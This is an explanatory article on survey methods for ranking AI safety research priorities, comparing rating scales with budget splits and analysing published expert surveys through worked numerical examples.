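# Rating or Dividing a Budget: How to Ask Experts about AI Safety Research Priorities

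## What are experts asked when AI safety research is prioritised?

AI safety research is technical work meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or a loss of human control. It includes testing what a model could help an attacker do and trying to trace how a model arrives at its answers. No funder can pay for all of it, so foundations, governments and the institutes that advise them survey experts about which areas deserve support.

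A survey's *elicitation format* is the form of question and answer used to obtain a judgement. Researchers can ask experts to rate how promising each area is, or to divide a fixed sum among the areas. The same expert, with the same beliefs, can put the areas in a different order under each format.

### Why a list of worthy topics is not enough

Funders can find many lists of AI safety research priorities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), with Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev as lead writers, came out of a May 2026 meeting and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI developers, government safety institutes and universities. It divides technical safety research into four areas: risk assessment, developing trustworthy systems, controlling running systems, and societal resilience, which covers preparing for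 failures and misuse that are not prevented. The writers hope it will inform research funding.

Its note for policymakers lists the research directions that experts judge most urgent in each of seven fields, from cyber misuse to loss of control. For biological and chemical security, these include studies of how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities, shared filters that keep weapons-related text out of training data, and screening of commercial DNA orders. The list is sensible, but neither the note nor the executive summary ranks the directions, scores them or attaches a sum of money to any of them. A foundation deciding whether to spend $10 million on DNA screening or on data filters would learn only that both are priorities. According to the conclusion, the contributors do not all agree on how to prioritise the objectives, and the lack of a ranking may partly explain why so many people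 could agree on the list.

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) made the same complaint in *Expert Survey* about the 2025 edition and other overviews of the field. They argued that without a ranking, funders risk following the most visible laboratories and the prevailing style of research.

### One expert, four formats

An imaginary expert, Ruth, has an exact view of how much harm funding would avert in each of three areas that appear in the 2026 *Singapore Consensus*. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model. Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model can, for example, carry out a cyberattack. Incident reporting is a system through which companies and governments tell one another about AI accidents and misuse. The table gives Ruth's view in arbitrary units of averted harm.

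| Area | Spent now | Harm averted by each successive $10 million | Harm averted if solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | $60 million | 5, 5, 4, 4, then 3 each time | 60 |
| Dangerous-capability tests | $40 million | 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 | 30 |
| Incident reporting | nothing | 9, 3 | 12 |

The first $10 million spent on dangerous-capability tests averts 8 units of harm, the next $10 million averts 7, and the area is solved after $50 million. Solving interpretability would avert twice as much harm as solving dangerous-capability tests, but at Ruth's rates it would take $180 million.

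In a *rating*, Ruth scores each area separately, here from 1 (unimportant) to 5 (very important). Thinking of each problem as a whole, she gives interpretability 5, dangerous-capability tests 4 and incident reporting 2. She could have given all three a 5, because one score does not limit the next. That freedom is pleasant for the expert but less helpful to a funder who gets back only fours and fives.

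In a *budget split*, which survey researchers also call a constant-sum task, Ruth divides a fixed total among the listed areas. Suppose 100 points stand for the $100 million now spent on the three areas, and she may reallocate all of it. She puts each $10 million where it averts the most harm and ends up with 50 points for dangerous-capability tests, which now rank above interpretability at 40, and 10 for incident reporting. If a colleague then persuades her that incident reporting deserves 20 points, she has to take the extra 10 from the other two areas. Her answer is therefore *zero-sum*, because giving more to one listed area requires giving less to another, even if she thinks no worse of the area that loses.

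In the third format, experts choose between two areas, for example whether the next $10 million should go to interpretability or to incident reporting. Ruth picks incident reporting because nobody has funded it yet and its first $10 million averts 9 units, while another $10 million for interpretability averts 3. She is comparing *marginal value*, the good done by the next unit of money, rather than the value of each area as a whole. Her pick doesn't show how large the difference is. She would also pick dangerous-capability tests over interpretability, where the gap is only 4 to 3, and the two answers would look equally firm on paper. If she were asked "Which area matters more?", she would choose interpretability over either.

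The last format is a scale on which Ruth marks whether each area should get much less than it gets now, less, the same, more or much more. She marks "much more" for incident reporting and "more" for dangerous-capability tests. Her answer for interpretability depends on whether she thinks the total budget can grow. If she imagines new money coming into the field, she can answer "more", because a further $10 million there still does some good and takes nothing from anyone else. If she assumes that the $100 million is all there is, she has to answer "less", because her own budget split cuts interpretability from $60 million to $40 million. Two experts who agree on every number in the table could therefore give opposite answers unless the question makes clear where the money comes from.

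### What "priority" can mean

Ruth's answers differ because "priority" has several meanings, not because she changed her mind. She ranks interpretability first when it means the value of solving an area's problems, incident reporting first when it means the value of the next dollar spent on the area, and dangerous-capability tests first when it means the area's proper share of a total.

Much expert elicitation about AI measures the size of problems. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's responses in between. Their 272 experts judged 24 risks. For 18 of the 24, the panel estimated at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments carry on as they are. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than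 a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The researchers wanted the estimates to help decision-makers allocate finite resources. However, the experts judged how likely and how severe the harms are, who is exposed and who is responsible, but not how tractable each risk is, meaning how far a stated amount of extra money or effort would reduce it.

In the study's second scenario, governments and companies adopt pragmatic mitigations, and only five risks stay above 10%. Competition between developers, which is at 16.6% under business as usual, falls to 10% or below. Comparing the scenarios gives some idea of how much of each risk a concerted effort could remove, but the study does not estimate what that effort would cost, so a funder still cannot tell what the next grant would achieve.

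*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports expert judgements of both importance and cost-effectiveness. The project drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 people from industry, government and civil society, and its senior authors come from the security company Irregular and the research organisation RAND. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI assets ranked first for importance. An open repository of security guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness but was not among the ten most important areas. None of the five most important areas was among the five most cost-effective. Some areas ranked fairly high on both measures. Systems for sharing information about threats and incidents, for example, came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. The exact positions deserve little weight because the panel was so small,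 but the two rankings differ greatly at the top. The difference is easy to understand, since a deterrence strategy is very important but takes a national government to carry out, whereas a repository is useful and cheap.

An area can also be important even though extra research money would do little for it. The 2026 *Singapore Consensus* judges the science on child safety and image-based abuse to be comparatively mature. It names research still worth doing there, but says the main obstacles are a lack of standardisation, limited adoption and safeguards that users can easily remove. The gravity of the abuse is therefore a poor measure of what another research grant would achieve, since some of the remaining work is getting companies to use methods that already exist.

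Dividing a budget in proportion to the size of each problem can avert less harm than another split would. Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, which they say advises allocating effort in proportion to expected harm. Suppose Ruth followed a similar rule and divided the $100 million in proportion to the harm that solving each area would avert. Rounded to the nearest $10 million, interpretability would get $60 million, dangerous-capability tests $30 million and incident reporting $10 million. By her own table, this would avert 54 units of harm, slightly less than the 57 from the split she chose. The shortfall is larger if she thinks interpretability is nearly intractable, with each $10 million averting only one unit. Solving it would still avert 60 units, so under the rule she would still give it $60 million. The whole budget would then avert 36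 units, when another split could avert 45.

A good question about the size of a problem can still be the wrong one for a funder. The choice between asking experts to rate areas and asking them to divide a budget depends on whether the question is meant to measure the value of solving an area, the value of the next dollar spent on it, or the share of the budget it should receive.

### Two methods from economics

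Economists have spent decades trying to learn what people value when no market sets a price. Their *stated preference methods* infer value from people's answers to questions about hypothetical payments or choices. Two of these methods are closely relevant to surveys of experts.

In *contingent valuation*, an interviewer describes a change, such as cleaner water in a lake, and a way of paying for it, such as a higher tax. The respondent then says how much she would pay, or whether she would pay a particular amount. The method is called contingent because her answer depends on the scenario described. Economists took it up in the 1960s to value outdoor recreation, and later applied it to clean air, wilderness and the damage from oil spills. Like clean air, a lower risk of disaster from AI is not something people can buy. Anyone who asks experts to assign sums of money to research areas is attempting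 something similar, and can learn from both the failures and the successes of the earlier surveys.

In a *discrete choice experiment*, respondents choose repeatedly among options that differ in several features, and never have to name a sum. The method grew out of market research and transport studies in the 1970s and 1980s, when planners wanted to know things like how much extra fare travellers would accept for a shorter journey. Health and environmental economists adopted it later. Researchers vary the features from one choice to the next, which lets them estimate how much of one feature people will give up to get more of another. If price is one of the features, they can express the estimate in money. For Ruth, the options might be grants that differ in area, size and duration. Her single choice between interpretability and incident reporting did not show how wide the gap was. A series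 of choices with varying sums would begin to show it. If she still preferred $10 million for incident reporting when the alternative was $20 million for interpretability, the gap would have to be more than slight.

Neither method can be applied unchanged to AI safety research. In contingent valuation, a respondent says how much of her own money she would give for a cleaner lake, so her income limits her answer. Ruth advises on somebody else's money. If a survey lets her name any sum for interpretability, her own finances don't limit her answer, so the question has to set a limit. Her task is also harder. The lake respondent says what cleaner water is worth to her, while Ruth has to predict what research will achieve, and her prediction can turn out to be false.

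Experts who advise on how to spend the money may also receive some of it. Gekker and colleagues disclose a related conflict of interest in their study. Three of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing and assessment, and several of the study's recommendations match its services. One of these, specifications for top-tier red-teaming (simulated attacks that look for a system's weak points), ranked second for cost-effectiveness. The experts' input determined the rankings, but Irregular's researchers helped to design the interviews and the workshop. RAND had reviewers without a financial stake check for this kind of bias. Economists surveying people about a lake have less reason to worry, because they are trying to measure the respondents' own interest in it.

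## What does a rating of promise measure?

O'Brien and colleagues surveyed experts for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, between December 2024 and March 2025. They divided technical safety research into 20 categories and 105 sub-areas, ranging from securing data centres to the mathematics of why neural networks learn. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 took part. Each respondent picked the categories that matched her expertise and rated, on average, about ten sub-areas within them.

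For each sub-area, she rated her agreement with two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The *importance* statement was that "resolving the core challenges of this sub-area" and then "implementing the resulting solutions" would "significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI, where severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic impact. The *tractability* statement was that an "additional targeted investment of approximately $10 million over the next two years" would bring "significant, measurable advancements" on the sub-area's problems. O'Brien and colleagues averaged the answers to each statement and multiplied the two averages to get the sub-area's promise score, which cannot exceed 25.

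In Ruth's table, importance corresponds to the harm averted if an area is solved, and tractability to how far the next $10 million would get. But an expert's agreement with either statement doesn't measure how large she thinks the effect would be. If she strongly agrees, she is sure that the effect would be significant, and she decides for herself what counts as significant. Suppose Ruth is certain that one line of research would cut the risk by 5%, and thinks another has a 30% chance of cutting it by half. On average, the second would cut the risk by 15%, three times as much. If she counts 5% as significant, she should still strongly agree about the first and disagree about the second, because the second will probably do nothing.

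The definition of severe harm has no upper limit either. An area that would prevent an accident with 200 deaths can get the same rating of 5 as one that would prevent a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues, who wanted to measure catastrophic harm, set their threshold for deaths ten thousand times higher.

### First place rests on seven answers

The table shows ten of the 76 sub-areas that O'Brien and colleagues ranked, with shortened names.

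| Rank | Sub-area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for deception and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
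| 6 | Detecting hidden capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 12 | How language models reason | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) | 17.50 |
| 15 | Controlling untrusted models | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 17.00 |
| 23 | Confidential computing | 4.57 (7) | 3.43 (7) | 15.67 |
| 44 | Access control | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |
| 76 | Optimisation and loss landscapes | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

The scores at the top of the ranking are close together. Forecasting new abilities came first and controlling untrusted models came fifteenth, but their tractability scores are identical. Their ranks differ only because three people answered "strongly agree" about the importance of forecasting, while four people averaged "agree" about the importance of control.

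With so few raters, a single answer can change an area's rank a lot. If one of the three people who rated forecasting had answered "agree", it would have come third, and "neutral" would have put it sixth. If one of the four people who rated the importance of controlling untrusted models had rated it one step higher, that area would have tied with the one in ninth place. The rank of the sixth-place area, detecting hidden capabilities, is much more stable. Sixteen people rated it and mostly agreed, and a one-step change by any of them would move it by no more than one place. O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as directional, which is fair, but a funder who skims the list will still see forecasting first and hidden capabilities sixth.

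The broad pattern deserves more trust than the exact order. Nine of the top fifteen areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms, and the mathematical theory of deep learning is at the bottom. But the wording of the tractability statement may have contributed to this pattern, because it required "measurable" advancements within two years, which are easier to promise when building tests than when proving theorems.

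O'Brien and colleagues described their fifteen leading areas as those with an average of at least 4 on both questions, but two of them fall short on tractability. Research into how language models reason scored 3.50, and research into safety in interactions between several AI agents scored 3.86. The published list is the fifteen areas with the highest promise scores. Applying the cut-off strictly would replace those two with the areas ranked 16th and 19th. The slip is small, but it means that a funder with $10 million would find an area on the list for which the experts' average answer was halfway between "neutral" and "agree" when they were asked whether $10 million would do much.

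Another 29 sub-areas got no score because O'Brien and colleagues left out any that had fewer than three ratings on either question. This rule excluded every sub-area in five categories: fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy, and safety in systems other than language models. Among respondents who gave their background, 84% came from machine learning or computer science, which probably explains part of this pattern. Some of the missing topics are important, including auditing mechanisms, ways to prevent AI from concentrating power, and tests of whether AI can automate AI research. Readers could easily mistake a missing score for a low one, and a funder who worked down the ranking would never come across these areas.

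### How access control came 44th

Access control means limiting who and what can reach a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run the model. It might involve requiring several people to approve a request, or checking everything that goes in and out. It scored 4.75 for importance. Of the 76 ranked areas, two scored higher and one scored the same.

However, the experts leaned slightly against the claim that $10 million would make much difference to access control, giving it 2.75 for tractability. Multiplying 4.75 by 2.75 gives 13.06, which ranks access control 44th, just behind research into better ways of eliciting people's preferences (3.60 times 3.67). If access control had matched the deception tests' tractability score, it would have tied with them for third.

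The score should work this way for a foundation with $10 million to spend, but a government with $500 million is in a different position. O'Brien and colleagues recognised this and published a separate list of areas with a large gap between importance and tractability, with access control at the top. They suggested that governments pay for larger programmes.

The answers don't fully support that advice, because the respondents judged what $10 million would do and weren't asked about $100 million. One expert might give access control a low score because the work is expensive, in which case the solution is a bigger programme. Another might give it the same score because she thinks AI companies already know what to do but find it inconvenient, in which case a bigger programme could also fail.

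### What multiplying takes for granted

Multiplying importance by tractability makes sense when both are real quantities. Ruth thinks that solving dangerous-capability tests would avert 30 units of harm, and that the next $10 million would go about 13% of the way. Multiplying the two gives 4 units, the figure in her table for that $10 million. The same calculation gives 3 units for interpretability (5% of 60) and 9 for incident reporting (75% of 12).

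Agreement scores don't work this way. Suppose Ruth keeps the 5, 4 and 2 that she gave the three areas for importance. For tractability, she disagrees (2) that $10 million would significantly advance interpretability, is neutral (3) about dangerous-capability tests, and strongly agrees (5) about incident reporting. The products are 10 for interpretability, 12 for dangerous-capability tests and 10 for incident reporting. Incident reporting ties for last, even though she believes the next $10 million would do two to three times as much good there as in either of the other areas. This happens because the scale understates the differences between her beliefs. She thinks $10 million would go fifteen times as far towards solving incident reporting as towards solving interpretability, but her tractability score for incident reporting is only two and a half times as high.

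A promise score therefore assumes that the steps on the scale are equal, so that going from "neutral" to "agree" is worth as much as going from "agree" to "strongly agree". It also assumes that the scale has a meaningful zero, one step below "strongly disagree". Nobody told the respondents either of these things. If the same five answers ran from 0 to 4, the top of the ranking would hardly change, though access control would slip from 44th to 48th. If they ran from −2 to 2, the method would break down. Research on optimisation and loss landscapes, which came last, has two negative averages under that numbering, and two negatives multiply to a positive. It would overtake access control, which has one positive average and one negative. No sensible researcher would multiply scores numbered that way, but the labels on the boxes are the same in every case. (Multiplying the averages can also give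 a different result from averaging each expert's own product, which is a separate problem.)

### The same scale with different numbers

Gekker and colleagues also began with importance ratings from 1 to 5, which 14 workshop participants gave to 68 possible security projects. Before averaging, they replaced 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, because they thought these numbers fitted the descriptions in the scoring guide. A 5 therefore counts for ten times as much as a 4, whereas in the promise score it counts for a quarter more.

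This choice put the national deterrence strategy in first place. Its published average is 46.89, and only one combination of ratings can produce it: four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and a 2, from nine raters. Those ratings average 4.0 on the original scale. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect a model's weights even while the model is running, came fourth with 42.73, although its average on the original scale works out to be higher, at about 4.4. Nearly everyone at the workshop thought confidential computing was important, while the deterrence strategy had some lukewarm raters and a larger share of 5s.

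The same substitution could reverse parts of the O'Brien ranking. Access control's average of 4.75 from four raters must mean three 5s and a 4, which would become 77.5. If all four raters of controlling untrusted models answered "agree", their average would become 10. Multiplying these averages by the unchanged tractability scores would give access control 213 and controlling untrusted models 42.5. Access control, ranked 44th, would then be far ahead of controlling untrusted models, ranked 15th, even though the experts' answers were the same.

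Neither numbering is obviously better. If a few research areas matter ten times as much as the rest, a scale with equal steps hides the difference, and Gekker and colleagues are right to stretch it. But their conversion makes the result depend heavily on who gives 5s and, as they admit, may amplify extreme ratings. Asking the experts for the quantities directly would avoid guessing how to convert the ratings, provided that the experts can estimate them.

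To estimate cost-effectiveness, Gekker and colleagues asked seven other experts how much effort each project would take. Two researchers also searched for existing work on the same problem. The formula was:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (number of existing efforts + 1))

The extra 1 stands for the new project. If three groups already work on a problem, a fourth gets credit for a quarter of its importance. O'Brien and colleagues instead left respondents to judge what an "additional" $10 million would add to current spending. The formula is more transparent, but it counts a small group the same as a large one and leaves out any work that companies keep secret.

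In practice, the ranking depends much more on the formula's denominator, which reflects estimates of effort and existing work, than on what the workshop thought was important. Among the 20 projects with published scores, importance varies by a factor of about five, from 8.75 to 46.89, while the denominator is roughly 4 for the open repository of security guidance and roughly 2,000 for confidential computing. The repository therefore ranked first despite having the lowest importance of the 20.

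Only two projects made the top ten on both measures. One of them, protocols for auditing AI companies and their systems, had the second-highest cost-effectiveness score. Gekker and colleagues kept it on the importance list but left it out of the published cost-effectiveness list, so specifications for red-teaming moved up to second. Irregular's own announcement, *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026), does count assessment protocols among the most cost-effective priorities.

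### Asking about promise without defining it

A simpler approach is to ask experts how promising an area is without defining "promising". The technology company AE Studio did this in 2024 with about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. It recruited them through posts on two online forums. They rated broad research directions from "very unpromising" to "very promising", and the company converted the answers to a scale from −2 to 2. Evaluations and interpretability scored highest, and theoretical work scored lowest.

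Much of this agrees with what O'Brien and colleagues found a year later, except on interpretability. In their survey, the highest-ranked interpretability topic, checking whether the methods are reliable, came 13th. Feature and circuit analysis, which tries to identify the parts of a model that carry out a particular computation, came 60th, and its seven raters disagreed about its importance more than the raters of almost any other area. AE Studio's respondents may have liked interpretability as a field without having much faith in each of its methods, or some of them may have taken "promising" to mean "interesting to work on". The question didn't mention a harm to prevent or a sum to spend, and the answers don't show which explanation is right.

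Most of the same researchers also doubted that current alignment research was on track to solve the problem in time. The two views are compatible, because an area can be the most promising one available and still not be good enough. A high average rating is therefore weak evidence about whether the whole portfolio will work.

### How people use a five-point scale

Ratings tend to bunch at the top of the scale. Of the 76 areas that O'Brien and colleagues ranked, 40 have an average importance of at least 4. The experts seem to agree that solving any one of these 40 would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm. They could be right, since the survey covered areas that researchers had already thought worth pursuing. But a funder who can pay for only five of the 40 gets little help from the ratings in choosing which five.

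Bunching also makes experts look more united than they are. Someone who thinks an area is very important and someone who thinks it is the most important thing in the world both have to tick 5. All five areas with the strongest agreement in the O'Brien survey are among the top fifteen, perhaps partly because averages close to 5 leave little room for ratings to differ. In Saeri and colleagues' survey, experts also agreed most about the groups they rated as highly vulnerable or primarily responsible.

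People also use the same scale differently. *SENNA Inventory for the Assessment of Social and Emotional Skills* discusses research on 10- to 20-year-olds in which some respondents ticked 4 and 5 far more often than 1 and 2 whatever the question, and others did the opposite. Experts are presumably more careful than teenagers, so the effect may be smaller among them, but one professor can still answer "agree" where another with the same opinion answers "strongly agree". This wouldn't matter much if everyone rated every area, because a generous rater would lift them all. In the O'Brien survey, however, different people rated different areas, often only three or four of them. An area that happened to get three generous raters could finish well ahead of one that got three strict raters, even if all six thought equally well of both.

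Asking people whether they agree with a statement also invites *acquiescence*, the tendency of some people to agree with whatever they read. According to *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores*, one explanation is that readers first accept a statement automatically and only then reconsider it. Reconsidering takes effort, and a tired or uninterested respondent may not bother. Both statements in the O'Brien survey were favourable to the area, so acquiescence would raise the ratings of both importance and tractability.

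The bias is probably weaker among researchers than among the general public. *Clusters of cultures*, a study of survey answers across Europe, cites evidence that acquiescence is more common among less educated and older people, and that it varies between countries. If all the experts had the same slight tendency to agree, the order of the areas would hardly change, but the absolute scores would be distorted more. O'Brien and colleagues report that 52 of their 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable, and present this as a sign of broad optimism. But respondents rated about ten areas each on average, mostly in their own fields, and needed to agree with both statements for only one of them, so it is unsurprising that nearly all of them did.

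The literature review *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality* reports that people give better answers when the options name the thing being measured. For example, a researcher can ask how good or bad respondents' health is instead of whether they agree that it is good. An AI survey could easily do the same by asking how much of the risk solving an area would remove, with options from "none" to "more than half". This would also partly solve Ruth's problem with the word "significantly", because she would no longer have to choose her own threshold.

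### When experts grade their own field

O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had written the example papers for each sub-area, then asked them to rate the categories they knew best. Many of them could therefore apply for the money themselves, and because the survey was anonymous, nobody can check whether they favoured their own work.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that having experts rate their own fields makes the bias more uniform. If every group adds half a point to its own area, the order stays about the same. But some fields may be more enthusiastic about themselves than others. The three deep learning theorists who rated research on optimisation and loss landscapes gave it an average of only 2.00 for importance, although they had chosen that category as a match for their expertise. This is decent evidence that experts don't automatically praise their own subject. It's less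 reassuring about comparisons between fields, because a theorist who studies why networks learn may never have claimed to be preventing disasters, while someone who builds tests for biological weapons probably makes that claim regularly when applying for grants.

Having everyone rate every area would replace a conflict of interest with ignorance, since a specialist in secure hardware, for example, has little basis for judging whether $10 million would advance the theory of deep learning. It would be better to ask respondents which areas they work in, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest for future surveys, and compare insiders' scores with those of informed outsiders. But with three or four raters per area, there would hardly be enough outsiders to make the comparison.

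### What ratings do well

Despite these faults, ratings let an expert judge one area without knowing anything about the other 104, and skip any she doesn't know. This is why 53 people, most of whom spent only a short time on the survey, could cover 76 areas. The number of ratings per area is uneven as a result, but readers can see this from the count beside each average, which shows that three people rated forecasting and sixteen rated hidden capabilities. If O'Brien and colleagues had made everyone answer every question, the counts would have looked better, but many of the answers would have been guesses.

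Like Ruth, an expert can give every area a 5. If she believes that the whole field deserves much more money, those ratings accurately reflect her opinion.

The areas compete only once somebody turns the ratings into a ranking. An expert who gives a rival area a 5 may then push her own out of the top fifteen. O'Brien and colleagues told respondents at the start that their answers would help guide funding. An expert who wanted money for her field therefore had a reason to give it 5s, and the format let her do so without lowering any other rating.

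## What does dividing a fixed budget measure?

When experts divide a fixed budget, an expert who wants more money for her own field has to take it from another. Her answer therefore reveals more about her priorities than if she had rated every field a five, but only if she knows what money she is dividing.

### What the respondent needs to know

The instruction "Divide 100 points among these areas" is too vague. Respondents need to know how large the budget is, how many years it has to last, whether it is new money or includes everything the field already has, and how much each area gets now.

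The Copenhagen Consensus Center (2012), which compares ways of spending money on global problems, put most of this into one sentence. It asked a panel of economists, including Nobel laureates, what they would pay for first if they had "an additional $75 billion over the next four years" to improve the world. The word "additional" meant that no existing programme had to lose funding. The Center described the sum as a 15% increase on current aid spending. The panel considered nearly 40 proposals, with costs and benefits estimated by the teams behind them, and chose 16 that fitted within the budget.

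The Center's question left out how much each problem was already receiving, and this information can change people's answers. *How information affects support for education spending* (Lergetporer, Schwerdt and colleagues, 2018) reports survey experiments in Germany and the United States. In both countries, telling respondents how much the government already spent on education reduced support for spending more. The effect depended on what respondents knew beforehand, which suggests that the figure corrected a mistaken belief.

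AI safety experts presumably know their field's finances better than most taxpayers know the school budget, but the figures change quickly. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, an online overview, estimates that Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, gave $400 million in 2025 and will give $1 billion in 2026, and that the OpenAI Foundation will go from nothing to $250 million. These are best guesses, and they are not broken down by research area. Spending inside AI companies is even harder to establish. For Google DeepMind, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) gives only a figure for the whole company, £1.3 billion in 2024, which leaves out most of its spending on computing. A survey should therefore print its own estimate of what each area receives, even a rough one, so that all the experts start from the same figures.

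### The best split when returns diminish

If every extra million dollars did as much good as the last, an expert who wanted to do the most good on average would give the whole budget to the area where she expected a million dollars to do the most good. She would do this even if she were unsure which area was best and expected her first choice to be only 1% better than the next. An expert who spreads her points may dislike risk or be acting out of habit, but the best reason to spread them is that returns diminish, so each extra million does less good than the one before.

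In *Part 4* of a series of posts on how to prioritise research, Cotton-Barratt (2015) proposed a "law of logarithmic returns", under which each doubling of a field's resources does about the same amount of good. Suppose a field has ten problems that cost $100,000 each to solve, ten that cost $1 million each and ten that cost $10 million each, and the hard problems are on average no more valuable than the easy ones. If researchers start with the easy problems, the first ten cost $1 million in total, the next ten $10 million and the last ten $100 million. Each batch does about as much good as the one before but costs ten times as much.

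Cotton-Barratt's evidence is that new drugs in the United States have been approved at a roughly steady rate while the resources spent on finding them have grown exponentially. He admits that the drug industry may have other problems too. He also expects the law to fail at the start of a field, when returns may be higher, and near its end, when they may be lower. The law is a reasonable first approximation for a research area that already has some funding and still has many unsolved problems.

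With this law, an expert can work out the best split exactly. Let cᵢ be an area's present funding and xᵢ the new money it receives. Let aᵢ be its value, meaning how much good a given proportional increase in its funding does. She has to choose the amounts of new money that make the following sum, taken over all the areas, as large as possible:

sum of aᵢ log(cᵢ + xᵢ), where the xᵢ add up to the budget B

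The next dollar spent on an area adds aᵢ/(cᵢ + xᵢ) to this sum. If it would add more in one area than in another that is also getting new money, she can improve the split by moving a dollar across. She has found the best split when the next dollar would do equally good work in every area that receives new money. Call that common level λ. Setting aᵢ/(cᵢ + xᵢ) equal to λ and rearranging gives:

xᵢ = max(0, aᵢ/λ − cᵢ)

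The "max" is there because she can't take back money that an area already has. If even the first new dollar in an area would add less than λ, the area gets nothing. She then sets λ at whatever level makes the amounts add up to B.

Another imaginary expert, Daniel, values interpretability at 5, monitoring AI agents at 4 and confidential computing at 3. These areas already have $60 million, $20 million and $10 million, and he has another $30 million to divide. The first new dollar adds 5/60 ≈ 0.08 in interpretability, 4/20 = 0.20 in monitoring and 3/10 = 0.30 in confidential computing, so it adds the least in the area he values most. In the best split, λ is about 0.117 and interpretability gets nothing. The table shows this split and the best splits for other budgets.

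| New money ($ million) | Interpretability (value 5, has 60) | Monitoring agents (value 4, has 20) | Confidential computing (value 3, has 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 30 | 0 | 14.3 | 15.7 |
| 100 | 19.2 | 43.3 | 37.5 |
| 600 | 227.5 | 210 | 162.5 |

Daniel's opinion of the three areas is the same in every row, but he gives the most to confidential computing with $30 million and to monitoring with $100 million. Interpretability gets the largest sum only when the budget exceeds $390 million. He can therefore rate interpretability highest and still give it nothing, without contradicting himself. Interpretability's share also changes with the budget, from 0% of $30 million to 19% of $100 million and 38% of $600 million, so a foundation could badly misread its advisers if it asks them to divide "100 points" without naming a budget and then applies their shares to whatever sum it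 later has.

It matters at least as much whether the expert divides only new money or all the money in the field. Suppose Daniel can reallocate everything, the $90 million already there plus the new $30 million. Every area now starts from zero, so the best split is proportional to the values: $50 million for interpretability, $40 million for monitoring and $30 million for confidential computing. This is the order in which he would rate them, and the shares would be the same for any total. Interpretability now comes first, even though he has cut its funding by $10 million. It came last when he could divide only the new money, because he gave it nothing and had no way to show that he would have liked to cut its funding.

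Daniel's answer depends on how accurate his information about current spending is. If he believed that interpretability had $30 million rather than $60 million, he would give it $7.5 million of the new $30 million instead of nothing.

The split also depends on how quickly returns diminish. Cotton-Barratt mentions a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number. The number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total in mature fields, but with its square root in young ones, which flattens out more slowly. If Daniel keeps the weights 5, 4 and 3 but thinks returns follow a square root, interpretability still gets none of the $30 million, but monitoring gets $18.4 million and confidential computing $11.6 million, which reverses their order. Parts of AI safety research are young enough that experts could realistically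 disagree about how quickly returns diminish, and a funder who saw only the two splits couldn't tell whether they disagreed about that or about which area is more valuable.

### Why one share falls when another rises

A split depends only on how valuable the areas are relative to one another. If Daniel became convinced that all three areas were ten times as valuable as he had thought, his values would be 50, 40 and 30, but his best split would not change.

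Psychologists call such data *ipsative*. Clemans (1966), in *An Analytical and Empirical Examination of Some Properties of Ipsative Measures*, defined ipsative scores as those that add up to the same total for every person. Each expert's shares add up to 100, so they show how highly she rates each area relative to the others on the list, but not how highly she rates any area in absolute terms.

Comparing one expert's share with another's is therefore risky. Clemans illustrated this with made-up scores for ten graduate students. On a qualifying examination, one student scored 600 and another 500. He put all the scores on a common scale and then, for each student, added the same number to every score so that the total came to 100. The first student's examination score was now 23.5 and the second's 29.2. The first student's was lower because she had done even better on other measures than on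 the examination. Similarly, an expert who gives interpretability 20 points may think more highly of it than a colleague who gives it 30.

Another of Clemans's measures, the students' level of education, was the same for all ten. After the conversion, it varied more than any other measure because it now reflected differences in the other measures. So experts who agree completely about the value of one area can give it very different shares of the budget, which a reader could mistake for disagreement about that area.

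Fixed totals also distort correlations. Suppose experts divide a budget among k areas, and the shares of every area vary equally, with variance σ². Since each expert's shares add up to 100, the total doesn't vary at all. The variance of a total is the sum of the separate variances plus the covariances between every pair, so if r is the average correlation between two areas:

kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ² = 0, which gives r = −1/(k − 1)

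The average correlation has to be −0.5 with three areas and −0.25 with five, whatever the experts think. Clemans proved that if the original scores are all equally correlated, every pair has a correlation of exactly −1/(k − 1) after his conversion, however strong the original correlation was. For example, if experts who think highly of one of five areas also tend to think highly of the other four, they will still appear to be trading every area off against every other once their scores have to add up to a constant.

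On a long list, such as the 105 areas in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, the average effect would be tiny, about −0.01. But a budget survey is more likely to use five or ten broad areas, because few people could divide money sensibly among 105 narrow ones.

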